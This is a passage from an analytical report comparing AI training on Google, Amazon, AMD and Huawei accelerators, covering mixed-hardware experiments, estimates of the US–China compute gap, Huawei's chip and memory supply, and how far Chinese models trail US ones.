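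Mature software also makes it routine to continue a run on fewer chips. About three-quarters of the way through this run, the team lost three-quarters of its chips. It continued on the rest with the same settings, and the speed per chip changed by less than 1%. In a side experiment, changing the shape of the model's attention layers to suit Ironwood's matrix units made training 12.4% faster. Similar redesigns also made training faster on Ascend.

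Even Google had trouble moving a model to different hardware. At one point the new run seemed to be learning better than the original because a bug in the data-loading code had let the model memorize some of the data. The team noticed only because it also tested the model on text held back from training.

### Trainium and Claude

Amazon designs its own accelerator, Trainium, and the chip's most important customer is Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In November 2024, Anthropic named Amazon its primary training partner and said its engineers were writing low-level code for Trainium alongside Amazon's chip designers. In October 2025, Amazon announced that Project Rainier, a cluster of nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips, was running. Amazon expected Anthropic to be using more than a million Trainium2 chips by the end of that year.

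Those numbers cover both training and inference, so they don't give the size of any single training run. Neither company seems to have published a failure rate, goodput or MFU for training Claude on Trainium, or said which stages of which models ran on it. Anthropic also uses TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, and it found in 2025 that mixing chips causes its own bugs.

Claude is therefore weaker evidence than Gemini that a developer can do without Nvidia. Anthropic's choice of Trainium is still some evidence, because the company could have bought other chips. But Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, which gives both companies reasons to use Trainium beyond its performance.

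### AMD

The most detailed account of pre-training on AMD hardware is of a much smaller run, which the US start-up Zyphra described in November 2025. Its model, ZAYA1, is a mixture-of-experts model with 8.3 billion parameters, of which 760 million are active. Zyphra trained it on 1,024 MI300X GPUs in 128 machines, connected by AMD's Pollara network cards.

Zyphra trained on about 14 trillion tokens, which requires roughly 6 × 10²² FLOPs. Llama 3 took more than 600 times as much compute. The MI300X's 192 GB of memory made the job easier by letting Zyphra avoid some of the splitting across chips that larger models or smaller memories require. Zyphra also measured the cluster's network performance in detail and chose the model's dimensions to suit the chip.

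Zyphra and its partners gave the cluster's speed as more than 750 petaflops, which would be 56% of its theoretical peak. That figure is more likely to reflect the chips' performance in benchmarks than the MFU of the training run, since a model with so few active parameters rarely uses that much of a large chip's capacity.

ZAYA1 shows that AMD's chips, network and software can together train a competitive small model. It provides little evidence about keeping tens of thousands of chips synchronized. OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to deploy six gigawatts of AMD hardware, starting with a newer generation, but the agreement is not evidence of how well that hardware trains models.

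### What Huawei lacks

The table compares the four suppliers on conditions that could explain the difference in results. The quantities are a mix of plans, orders and estimates, so they show only the order of magnitude.

| | Google TPU | Amazon Trainium | AMD Instinct | Huawei Ascend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company controls chip, network and software | Yes, and it develops the models too | Yes | Yes, in ZAYA1's cluster | Yes |
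| Training chips in use since | 2017 | 2022 | 2023 (MI300X) | 2019 |
| Manufacturer | TSMC | TSMC | TSMC | Mainly SMIC in China |
| Quantity | Up to 1 million promised to Anthropic | Over 1 million planned for Anthropic by the end of 2025 | 6 gigawatts agreed with OpenAI | About 800,000 made in 2025 |

Huawei controls its whole system, as the other suppliers do. Google has a further advantage because the people who train Gemini help design the chips and can prepare their software before a new generation arrives. Huawei's customers have to start later, which is one reason Meituan and iFlytek needed its engineers on site. But Anthropic, another outside customer, also works closely with its supplier.

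Experience explains more, but a chip's age is a poor measure of it. Huawei launched the Ascend 910 in 2019, so it has had about as long with the chip as Google had with training TPUs before Gemini 1.0. Google spent those years training its own large models. Huawei has trained large models on Ascend too, but outside developers such as iFlytek and Meituan began only in 2023. Google also kept the same basic chip design for five generations, so much of what it learned on one carried over to the next. This helps explain how Google could train Gemini 2.5 successfully on a new chip, while Microsoft needed months to make its unfamiliar accelerators reliable.

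Google's experience may not apply to most other developers, because it began building its own software for TPUs a decade ago and few companies could afford to do the same. Others that leave Nvidia give up code, tools and trained staff, as DeepSeek discovered. This is a real obstacle, but it comes largely from the switch itself and shrinks as the new software improves. Meituan appears to have overcome it in about three years.

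A limited supply of chips is harder to fix with engineering. A Trainium2 has a 16-bit peak of about 667 TFLOP/s. The million that Amazon planned for Anthropic would therefore have slightly more computing power than all the chips Huawei was estimated to make in 2025, even if all of them were 910Cs.

The manufacturing gap is also growing. US export controls cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, though it still obtained some dies through intermediaries. The peak 16-bit throughput of Google's training chips rose fivefold from the v5p in 2023 to Ironwood in 2025, while that of Huawei's chips fell by about a quarter from the 910C to the 950DT.

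## Experiments with mixed hardware

A developer that can't get enough chips of one kind could try combining several kinds. In heterogeneous training, chips of different models or makers work on the same job, so they have to stay synchronised. They don't have to when an organisation uses different chips for different jobs, such as training on one kind and serving users on another, or when a country has several chip makers that each sell to different customers.

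### Two speeds in one job

Suppose a developer has 1,000 fast chips that together process 20 passages of text per second, and 1,000 slow chips that together process 10. Both groups hold complete copies of the model, and each training step uses 1,200 passages.

If each group gets 600 passages, the fast group finishes in 30 seconds and the slow group in 60. The groups have to combine their gradients before the next step, so the fast chips wait and the step takes a minute. But the fast chips could have processed the whole batch in a minute by themselves, so adding 1,000 slow chips hasn't made training any faster. If the slow chips were any slower, adding them would have made training slower.

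If the developer instead gives the fast group 800 passages and the slow group 400, both finish in 40 seconds, so no chip waits and training is 50% faster. The developer only has to weight the two groups' gradients so that every passage counts equally.

Another way to balance the work is to divide the model's layers unevenly. In a 30-layer model, the fast chips would hold 20 layers and the slow chips 10, as stages of one pipeline. But layers are a coarse unit. *ETH* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 40-layer model split into eight stages of five layers, where moving one layer changes a stage's work by 20%. Batches can be divided more finely, as in DeepSeek-V3, whose batch had at least 251 times as many passages as the model had layers.

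### Connecting chips from different makers

Each maker's communication library includes code that runs on its own chips, so Nvidia's library can't exchange data with AMD's. General-purpose libraries such as Gloo can connect the two, but they copy data from the accelerator to its host machine's memory, send it to the other host, and copy it onto the other accelerator. *HetCCL* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which those copies took more than 3.8 times as long as copies that stayed in accelerator memory.

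Their own library, HetCCL, avoids the detour by having the network cards read and write the accelerators' memory directly, using a networking standard that the different makers' servers share. The host processors still control each transfer. To add up gradients, each side receives the other's partial sums and adds them with its own maker's library.

HetCCL achieved 17 to 19 times Gloo's bandwidth, but training steps became only 9% faster for a 3-billion-parameter model and 17% faster for an 8-billion-parameter model, because computation took most of the time. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) also used direct transfers in *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* and reached up to 98% of the throughput of an all-Nvidia system on similarly small models. That comparison doesn't show how much of their own speed the AMD chips lost in the mixed system.

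Pipeline parallelism needs less of this machinery because neighbouring stages just pass results to each other. Many mixed systems therefore use one kind of chip within each stage, so that only these results pass between chips from different makers.

### When the faster chip has less memory

Dividing layers by speed works best if faster chips also have more memory, but this is often not the case with chips from different makers. In *MemX*, Meng, Sun and Zhu (2026) trained a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters on chips from two makers. They don't name the makers in this test, but the specifications match those they list for Biren's BR104P (about 300 TFLOP/s and 32 GB) and Huawei's 910B (about 256 TFLOP/s and 64 GB).

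The chip with less memory was 17% faster according to its specifications, but Meng and colleagues estimated that it was 1.9 times as fast in practice. When they therefore gave it 21 layers and the other chip 11, it ran out of memory. Dividing the layers according to memory, with 8 on the faster chip and 24 on the other, let the model train but left the faster chip idle about 59% of the time.

Meng and colleagues calculate that the second arrangement delivered only 55 of the chips' combined 156 TFLOP/s, a loss of 65%. That looks too pessimistic. Separately, the chips ran at 70 and 86 TFLOP/s. A pipeline that waits for the second chip to compute 24 of the 32 layers should deliver about 115 in total, or 57 per chip. The 55 is therefore probably an average per chip, which would make the loss about 30%. (The separate speeds also don't fit the claim that the first chip is 1.9 times as fast.)

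Their remedy is to recompute intermediate results only on the chips that are short of memory. They measured this on about 20 GPUs and simulated larger clusters.

Even chips from the same maker can be hard to mix. Huawei's 910B comes in versions with peaks of 376, 313 and 280 TFLOP/s, and the slowest version has half as much memory as the others. When existing software divided a 175-billion-parameter model by layers between the two faster versions, the slowest of those chips took up to 1.92 times as long as the fastest. Yu and colleagues divided the batch instead and trained 1.2 to 2 times as fast as that software, on up to 1,024 chips.

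### Tests on hundreds and thousands of chips

*HETHUB* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), one of the first large tests, combined 128 AMD GPUs with 640 accelerators from an unnamed maker. For a 70-billion-parameter model, uneven pipeline stages cut the time per step by 19% compared with equal ones.

The mixed cluster reached 92% of the two groups' separate speeds added together. Because most of the chips were of one kind, the total stayed high even though the AMD chips, each about twice as fast as the others, contributed only about 70% of what they could do alone. The paper's headline figure of 97.49% comes from a different cluster, which combined AMD chips with accelerators that were presumably Ascends, since they use Huawei's communication library.

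The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory went further a year later. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *H2*, used four unnamed types of chip to train a dense 100-billion-parameter model. They first measured each type separately, on 256 chips:

| Chip | 16-bit peak, compared with an Nvidia A100 | Memory | Tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 to 1 times | 96 GB | 136.9 |
| B | 0.5 to 1 times | 64 GB | 143.7 |
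| C | less than half | 32 GB | 46.2 |
| D | 1.5 to 2 times | 32 GB | 99.5 |

D was by far the fastest on paper but only the third fastest in practice, because it had to keep moving data to the host's memory.

A mixed cluster with 256 chips each of types A, B and C reached 109% of the combined speed of the three groups running separately. With 256 type D chips added, the figure was 104%. Results above 100% are possible because the early stages of a pipeline need the most memory, and a mixed cluster can assign them to the chips that have the most. The other chips then no longer have to recompute results or move data to the host. The comparison also favors the mixed cluster, because memory shortages slowed the separate groups. A larger uniform cluster could have spread the model across more chips and might have avoided some of those shortages.

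Those results also required a larger batch. Each group had used 2 million tokens per step when training separately, while the mixed clusters used 6 million and 8 million. With the batch kept at 2 million, the mixed clusters reached 90% with three types of chip and 77% with four, where the 256 chips of type D added only 38% of the speed they had when working alone. Since a developer can't keep enlarging the batch, the lower figures may be the better guide for a cluster that is already large.

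In a test with 1,408 chips of types A and B, dividing the layers evenly made each step take 26% longer than dividing them according to the chips' capabilities. Sending data through the hosts added 10%. The largest test used 2,432 chips.

| Experiment | Chips | Largest model | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 128 AMD and 640 unnamed | 140 billion | Combined speed of separate groups | 92%, measured with a 70-billion model |
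| Tang and colleagues | 768 of three types | 100 billion | Combined speed of separate groups | 109%, or 90% with the batch unchanged |
| Tang and colleagues | 1,024 of four types | 100 billion | Combined speed of separate groups | 104%, or 77% with the batch unchanged |
| Hu and colleagues | AMD and Nvidia | 8 billion | All-Nvidia system | Up to 98% |
| Wang and colleagues | Several makers' | 8 billion | Gloo on mixed hardware | Up to 17% faster steps |
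| Yu and colleagues | Up to 1,024 Ascend 910Bs of two versions | 175 billion | Older software for mixed hardware | 1.2 to 2 times as fast |

### No finished frontier model

All of these experiments tested speed on dense models, and none produced a finished large model. Tang and colleagues' 1,024 chips did useful arithmetic at about 2% of the rate that Meituan claims for LongCat-2.0. Yu and colleagues also checked that a 70-billion-parameter model learned normally, and its error stayed within about 0.1% of the error with other methods. But that check lasted 2,000 steps, or about 4 billion tokens if they used the same batch size as in their speed tests, while LongCat-2.0 trained on more than 35 trillion tokens.

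Mixture-of-experts models would be harder to train on mixed hardware, because the chips have to communicate more. Yu and colleagues' software doesn't yet support dividing experts among chips. These experiments also don't show how often a mixed cluster fails over several weeks. Engineers running such a cluster have to diagnose faults in two or more makers' software at once.

Cunningham writes that public evidence for training a single model across several vendors "remains limited". For frontier-size models, there seems to be none.

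### Moving a run between chips

The closest thing to a large model trained on mixed hardware is Ling-Plus, from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group. It has 290 billion parameters, 28.8 billion of them active. *Every FLOP Counts* (Ling Team, 2025) reports that Ant pre-trained it on 9 trillion tokens using five types of accelerator. That took about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, less than a sixth of LongCat-2.0's compute. Ant describes moving training from one type of chip to another, but doesn't say that different types were ever used together in one job.

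Ant labels the chips A to E without naming them. Chip D's specifications match Nvidia's H100 or H800, while chip A, the most widely available, resembles Huawei's 910B. Ant estimates that training on a trillion tokens would cost 6.35 million yuan on chip D and 5.08 million on cheaper hardware, a saving of 20%.

The saving probably came mostly from chip A, because it is the only one of the other four that offers more peak speed per yuan than D at Ant's hourly prices. The prices and costs imply an MFU of about 21% for D, and of about 18% for A if it did all the cheaper training. Cheap chips can therefore save money even when they use a smaller share of their peak speed. But the saving is an estimate based on computing costs, so it presumably leaves out the engineers' time.

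That time can be long. Ant found that some platforms lacked operations that mixture-of-experts models need, such as multiplying several experts' matrices at once, or performed them differently. Number formats can also differ. According to Cunningham, DeepSeek has run its models on Huawei's 910C by converting them from FP8 to an 8-bit integer format. The data also has to be moved, and just listing 190 million files took Ant more than six hours until it found a way to do it in ten minutes.

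For part of its work on large clusters, Ant also adopted a method that lets groups of chips train at different speeds. The groups train separately and can synchronise after a set time instead of a set number of steps, so a faster group completes more steps. This could suit mixed hardware, but Ant's published speed comparison doesn't test it on a mix of chips.

### Checking that the new chip gives the right answer

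A model can train on a new chip without errors and still learn the wrong thing. Ant warns that tiny differences in precision between two kinds of hardware can build up over a long training run and produce noticeably different models. Developers therefore have to check the model's results as well as the training speed.

Over several years, China Telecom went from training an early TeleChat model on 640 Nvidia A100s to training later versions on a cluster of up to 8,000 Ascends, as described in *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025). *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains how China Telecom and Huawei checked the calculations for the next generation.

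They begin by testing single operations. An ordinary processor computes each one at higher precision as a reference, and the Ascend's answer must match it within a tolerance that grows with the number of additions. For 16-bit numbers, the tolerance is 0.004 for fewer than 2,000 additions and 0.2 for 200,000.

The team also looks for extreme inputs. In one operation, a very small number appeared during the forward pass. The backward pass divided by it, which turned an acceptable error into an unacceptable one.

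Next, the team compares whole models on the old and new hardware:

1. It matches the settings, starting weights and data, then trains a tiny model on a single chip of each kind.
2. If the results agree, it adds chips, ways of dividing the model, and more parameters until a difference appears.
3. It saves the intermediate results from both systems at that point and looks for the first mismatch.

If a mismatch in the model's error appears at the very start, the fault is probably in the forward pass, but if it appears only after the first update, the gradients or the optimizer are more likely to be wrong.

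In tests before one run on thousands of chips, two software frameworks produced matching errors at first but different ones later. Liu and colleagues traced the difference to the software rather than the chip. The frameworks applied weight decay, a rule that shrinks the model's parameters slightly at each step, in different ways. Finding this before launch wasted much less computing time than finding it weeks into the run would have.

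Developers need the same checks when they change how they divide a model, even if the chips stay the same. A common mistake is to split a layer across several chips without scaling the gradients to match.

### Serving one model on several platforms

There is also good evidence from inference, where a fault can spoil answers but doesn't alter the model's weights. Anthropic serves Claude on Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia GPUs and Google TPUs. In August and September 2025, three bugs made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how the company found them.

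Two of the bugs affected only TPUs. In one, a wrong setting occasionally made unlikely tokens very probable, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer. In the other, the model calculated the probability of each possible next token at 16-bit precision, but the TPU compiler converted some of the later steps to 32-bit. Different parts of the system could then get different results for which token was most likely, and sometimes that token disappeared.

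Anthropic had been working around this problem since December 2024. It thought it had fixed the cause and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper fault in a fast method of finding the most probable tokens. Whether the fault appeared depended on what had run beforehand and whether debugging tools were on.

The third bug, which was unrelated to the type of chip, sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. In the worst hour, it affected 16% of requests to one model. Running Claude on multiple platforms still made the investigation harder, because users reported different symptoms at different rates. Anthropic's usual tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

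*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Zheng Yu, 2026) describes similar trouble on a single machine with 16 Ascend 910s. Getting two versions of a DeepSeek model to work took twelve changes to the source code, and some features that increase speed had to stay off to keep the answers correct. One fault corrupted the output without raising an error, but only when the model was split into pipeline stages, which the standard setup did not use. After the repairs, the model matched or beat its reference scores.

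These were inference bugs, but training uses compilers and low-precision arithmetic too, and a comparable fault there could change the model itself.

### Why China's chips don't form one cluster

China has at least half a dozen makers of AI accelerators besides Huawei, including Cambricon, Moore Threads and Biren. Their chips have different owners and locations, and use different software, networks and number formats. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, considers incompatibility between chips a major obstacle, according to *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

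Combining these chips would often speed up training only slightly, even if the software worked. Suppose a developer with 50,000 Ascends could add 10,000 equally fast chips from another maker, roughly as many as Biren has said are in use. The mixed cluster would have to run at 83% of the chips' combined speed to match the Ascends alone. At 90%, training would be 8% faster. At the 77% that Tang and colleagues measured with four types of chip, it would be about 7% slower. The extra chips would also make the job fail more often.

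The developer would usually do better to give the other chips separate work. Cunningham suggests using them for experiments, evaluations, fine-tuning and inference, which would keep large, uniform Ascend clusters free for the main training run. Software from SenseTime and the Shanghai laboratory can already assign separate jobs to different makers' chips. Since that run may use a fifth or less of a programme's compute, much of the smaller makers' supply could be useful for the other work.

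Some experimental results transfer between chips better than others. A small test of training data should give much the same result on any chip that calculates correctly. A test of which model design trains fastest has to use the same kind of chip as the final training run.

Reinforcement learning looks especially suitable for mixed hardware, because most of the chips only generate the model's attempts at tasks. In Reflection's run, about 80% of the GPUs did this, so in principle they could have come from another maker. But the model has to behave almost identically on the chips that generate attempts and the chips that train on them.

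That is difficult even on identical hardware. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with a DeepSeek model on 64 Ascend 910Cs, using one software system for training and another for generating attempts. The model sends each token to the six experts with the highest scores. When the sixth and seventh scores are nearly equal, a tiny rounding difference can change which expert gets the token, and the effect grows over 43 layers. After engineers aligned two of the calculations, training remained stable for 150 updates. Using chips from two makers would probably introduce more differences.

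Inference is the easiest work to spread across mixed hardware, because each copy of a model can run entirely on one maker's chips. When SenseTime released its nine-billion-parameter SenseNova Loop-9B in November 2026, more than ten Chinese chipmakers had it running on their hardware the same day. Chen also reports that Zhipu processed 62 trillion tokens with its GLM-5.3-Flash model in a trial on 100,000 domestic chips. The trial as described was inference, which doesn't require 100,000 chips to stay synchronized, although the article presents it as an example of training on domestic chips.

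## Estimates of how much the hardware slows frontier development

A developer that completes one training run on slow or unreliable chips still has to prepare the next, so its pace of development depends on how much training and testing its cluster can do in a year.

### Where the compute gap comes from

In the equation for training compute, a gap between two countries comes from differences in the number of chips, their peak speed, MFU and goodput. Epoch AI estimates the first two for Huawei and Nvidia. It expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million accelerators in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. It converts these to H100 equivalents using 8-bit peak speed for most chips and 16-bit peak speed for the Ascend 910C. Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, or 26 times as much.

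The other two factors, MFU and goodput, have to come from training runs. On large mixture-of-experts models, MFU has ranged from 19% to 34% on Ascend chips and was 21% on Beam's GB300s, so the table uses the same MFU for both Huawei and Nvidia. It uses a goodput of 90% for Nvidia, which is about what Meta reported for Llama 3. No developer has published a goodput for a long run on Chinese chips, so the Huawei column uses Cunningham's assumed range.

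| Factor | Nvidia | Huawei | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips produced in 2026 | 5.9 million | 1.5 million | 3.9 times |
| Average peak speed per chip, in H100s | 3.9 | 0.59 | 6.6 times |
| MFU | Assumed equal | Assumed equal | 1 |
| Goodput | 90% | 40–75% | 1.2 to 2.3 times |
| All four together | | | 31 to 59 times |

Peak speed is the largest factor in Nvidia's advantage, followed by the number of chips. If Huawei's chips never failed, their goodput would be 100% and they would do between 1.3 and 2.5 times as much training, but Nvidia would still have about a 24-fold advantage overall.

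The assumption about MFU may be too favorable to Huawei. Cunningham's estimates for a well-run GB300 cluster imply an MFU about 1.6 times as high as the 30% he assumes for Ascends. In that case, the gap would be 50 to 94 times, and perfect reliability would reduce it to about 38 times.

These comparisons cover one year's output from two companies, so they don't measure the gap between the two countries. Nvidia sells worldwide, US laboratories also use TPUs and Trainium, and Chinese laboratories own many Nvidia chips. Blablová and Rahman report that about a million Nvidia GPUs reached China legally in 2024, when Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs. Estimates of the gap in total computing capacity are therefore smaller. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the US advantage at about nine to one, and Dan Wang puts it at roughly seven to one in Freedom Frequency's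 *America and China*.

### A run the size of Kimi K3

Cunningham gives a more concrete measure of the delay caused by slow chips by estimating how long a training run the size of Kimi K3's would take on Chinese hardware. Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. It sends each token through 16 of its 896 experts, so 104 billion parameters are active per token.

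Moonshot hasn't said how many tokens it trained on, so Cunningham assumes 35 trillion, the figure for LongCat-2.0. His compute estimate is 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, about 10% more than the usual formula gives. He estimates that the run would take about 49 days on 50,000 Ascend 950DTs, with a range of 33 to 146 days. The same number of GB300s could in theory finish in around five days.

The estimate uses the same MFU (30%) and goodput (40–75%) as Cunningham's estimate for LongCat-2.0. With MFU fixed at 30%, those goodputs would give a range of only 45 to 85 days, so the published range must also reflect different MFUs, from roughly 17% to 41%. The table shows how many days the run would take with other combinations of MFU and goodput, using the 950DT's 16-bit peak of 547 TFLOP/s.

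| MFU | Goodput 40% | Goodput 60% | Goodput 75% | Goodput 90% | Goodput 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 127 | 85 | 68 | 56 | 51 |
| 30% | 85 | 56 | 45 | 38 | 34 |
| 40% | 63 | 42 | 34 | 28 | 25 |

At an MFU of 30%, a cluster that never failed would need 34 days instead of 49, which is still about seven times as long as the GB300s are supposed to take.

The five-day figure is optimistic, however. At the overall speed of Reflection's Beam run, 50,000 GB300s would need 16 to 18 days, assuming Reflection measured MFU against the 16-bit peak. The Ascend figure could also improve, because the 950DT is nearly twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic and Cunningham's estimate doesn't seem to account for that.

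The guessed token count matters as much as any of this, because training time is proportional to it. At 200 trillion tokens, roughly ByteDance's estimate for leading overseas laboratories, the run would take about 280 days on the Ascends and 29 on the GB300s, increasing the delay from six weeks to more than eight months.

A developer could also buy more chips. Cunningham calculates that 27,000 chips would finish the 35-trillion-token run in 90 days and 81,000 would finish it in 30. This assumes that training speed rises in proportion to the number of chips, and it leaves out the extra failures in a larger cluster. If the 950DTs failed as often as Reflection's GB300s and each restart took ten minutes, the smaller cluster could spend at most 86% of its time training and the larger one at most 63%. The 81,000 chips would then need about 41 days instead of 30.

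### Fewer experiments

Slow chips also delay the tests and post-training around the final run. The final run may take a fifth or less of a programme's compute. If it takes a fifth, the whole K3-sized programme would take 50,000 Ascend 950DTs 245 days. Cunningham estimates that such a programme would need 50,000 to 100,000 of these chips for much of a year.

At Cunningham's speeds, a laboratory with 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would spend 49 days of a year on the final training run, leaving 316 days, enough for about six more runs of the same size. A laboratory with 50,000 GB300s would spend five days on it, leaving 360 days, enough for 72 more. The Ascend laboratory would finish its final model only six weeks later, but could do less than a tenth as much other work that year.

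How much that slows progress is harder to estimate. Epoch AI argues that a laboratory with less compute has to run fewer or smaller experiments, and so finds fewer ways to improve its algorithms. Progress probably doesn't slow in proportion to the loss of compute, because researchers try the most promising ideas first and some work can't be done in parallel. Parrack suggests that a leading US laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese competitor might do research about 1.9 times as fast. If the same relation held for the two imaginary laboratories, the one with GB300s would have 11 times the compute but progress only about 3.4 times as fast. Parrack offers the 1.9 only as a rough figure, and it isn't a reliable guide to the effect of such a large gap.

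Chip failures slow experiments less than low chip speed does. A test on 500 chips fails a hundred times less often than a job on 50,000, and when one small test has to restart, the others can continue, whereas low peak speed slows every test.

### Huawei's roadmap to 2031

Peak speed is the largest part of the gap, so the slowdown depends heavily on how quickly Huawei can improve its chips. In July 2025, Blablová and Rahman found that Chinese chips were catching up in rated speed. The best Western chip was about ten times as fast as the best Chinese chip in 2018, but only three times as fast by 2025. A year later the trend had reversed. Epoch AI now puts the peak speed of Nvidia's B300 at almost seven times that of Huawei's Ascend 950, and expects the ratio between the two companies' chips to reach about 17.5 in 2027.

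Part of the reversal is because Epoch AI's seven-to-one ratio is for 4-bit arithmetic, which developers mostly use to run models rather than train them. In 16-bit arithmetic, the B300 is about 4.6 times as fast as a 950DT, which is still a wider gap than in 2025.

Huawei plans to double performance with the Ascend 960 in 2027 and again with the 970 in late 2028. Its manufacturer, SMIC, can't achieve much of that by shrinking transistors, because US export controls keep the best lithography machines out of China. The 950 and 960 use the same manufacturing process. The 970 will probably use a newer one, but Epoch AI expects that to increase transistor density by only 20%. Most of the fourfold gain therefore has to come from putting more silicon in each package.

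Huawei can make larger dies and packages, but doing so is expensive because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect and a package with more parts has more ways to fail during assembly. Nvidia is enlarging its packages too, and its manufacturer, TSMC, fits about twice as many transistors into each square millimetre as Huawei's manufacturer does. Epoch AI expects the 970 to be the first Ascend chip to approach the B200, four years after Nvidia introduced the B200.

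In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It expects to use this in phone chips first and in an Ascend chip in 2030. It aims to match the density of a much more advanced manufacturing process by 2031. Huawei reports that folding raised the transistor density of its 2026 phone chip by 54%.

Stacking is easier for phone chips than for large AI chips. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of small phone dies are free of defects, but at the same defect rate only 12% of dies the size of a large AI chip would work. A stack needs two good dies, so without testing before assembly, about half of the phone stacks would work but fewer than 2% of the large ones. Stacked AI chips also produce far more heat than stacked phone chips. Nvidia is expected to stack logic in 2028, two years before Huawei's first folded Ascend.

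### Chips without enough memory

Memory supply may limit Huawei more than chip speed does over the next few years. AI accelerators normally use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that sit beside the processor. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks before US controls took effect in late 2024, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. The table shows the production mix behind Epoch AI's estimate for 2026.

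| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | HBM stockpiled earlier or smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Half of the total are 950PRs, which Huawei designed for processing prompts, not for training. The 50,000 chips in Cunningham's K3 estimate would take about a sixth of the year's 950DTs. One developer might get that many, but several developers could not each get that many. The figures for smuggled memory are especially weak because Epoch AI infers them from unexplained revenue at two distributors and calls the result speculative.

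CXMT, China's main memory maker, was putting about 5,000 wafers a month into high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis expects that to reach 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese HBM alone would support only enough Huawei Ascend chips in 2028 to equal about a million H100s, around 1% of Nvidia's output.

Unlike the equation above, Epoch AI splits this gap into the supply of usable HBM and the computing obtained from each gigabyte of it. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much computing from each gigabyte, which gives it almost 200 times as much computing in total. By 2028 the HBM ratio should fall to 11 and the computing ratio should rise to 9, for a total gap of about 100 times. Huawei's lower computing per gigabyte would then account for nearly half of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

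Smuggled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would still leave Huawei's output far below Nvidia's. Even if Huawei obtained ten times as much HBM from smugglers as from Chinese suppliers in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

*China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that suppliers shipped about 2 million data-centre accelerators in China in the first half of 2026. That is more than Epoch AI expects Huawei to make all year, but the total includes foreign chips and counts slow and fast chips equally.

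They also report that China's installed AI computing power reached 2,592 exaFLOPs per second (an exaFLOP is a million teraFLOPs) by the end of September, up 146% in a year. If that figure measures 16-bit computation, it equals about 2.6 million H100s, roughly a ninth of what Nvidia will produce in 2026 alone.

### How far behind Chinese models are

If hardware slows Chinese developers, their models should trail those of US companies, and several organizations have measured the gap. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, Chinese models reached each level an average of seven months after the leading US models between 2023 and the end of 2025. The lag ranged from four to 14 months.

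The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in CAISI (2026), found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro was about eight months behind. Its method comes from educational testing. Each model gets a capability score, θ, and each question a difficulty, δ, and the chance that the model answers correctly is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \delta)}}$$

CAISI chose the values that best fit results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then found that US models had reached V4-Pro's score around the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.

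The tests DeepSeek chose for its own report suggest a lag of only about two months. V4-Pro did nearly as well as the best US model on competition mathematics, scoring 97% against 100% on one test. But on an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44% against 78%. Developers can tune a model for public benchmarks, deliberately or not, so CAISI's use of unpublished tests makes its eight-month estimate more believable.

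Assessments of Kimi K3 differed even more. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that it had beaten the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in a ranking for designing web pages and other user interfaces. A week after K3's release, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported much weaker results in hacking. K3 achieved full control of the target program in none of 41 tasks, while the best US models did so in an average of 20. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best US models.

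Estimates from later in the year mostly fall between six and nine months. A forum commenter replying to *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026) noted that Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, scored 162 on Epoch AI's index, a level GPT-5.5 Pro had first passed six months earlier. Wang puts the US lead at six to nine months. Ahmed (2026) warns of a lag of up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

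Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, seem to be somewhat closer to the frontier. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that they had trailed closed models by an average of four months since January. According to The Decoder, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. Many of the best open models are Chinese, but these figures compare open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with those from other countries.

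### Why the lag doesn't measure the hardware

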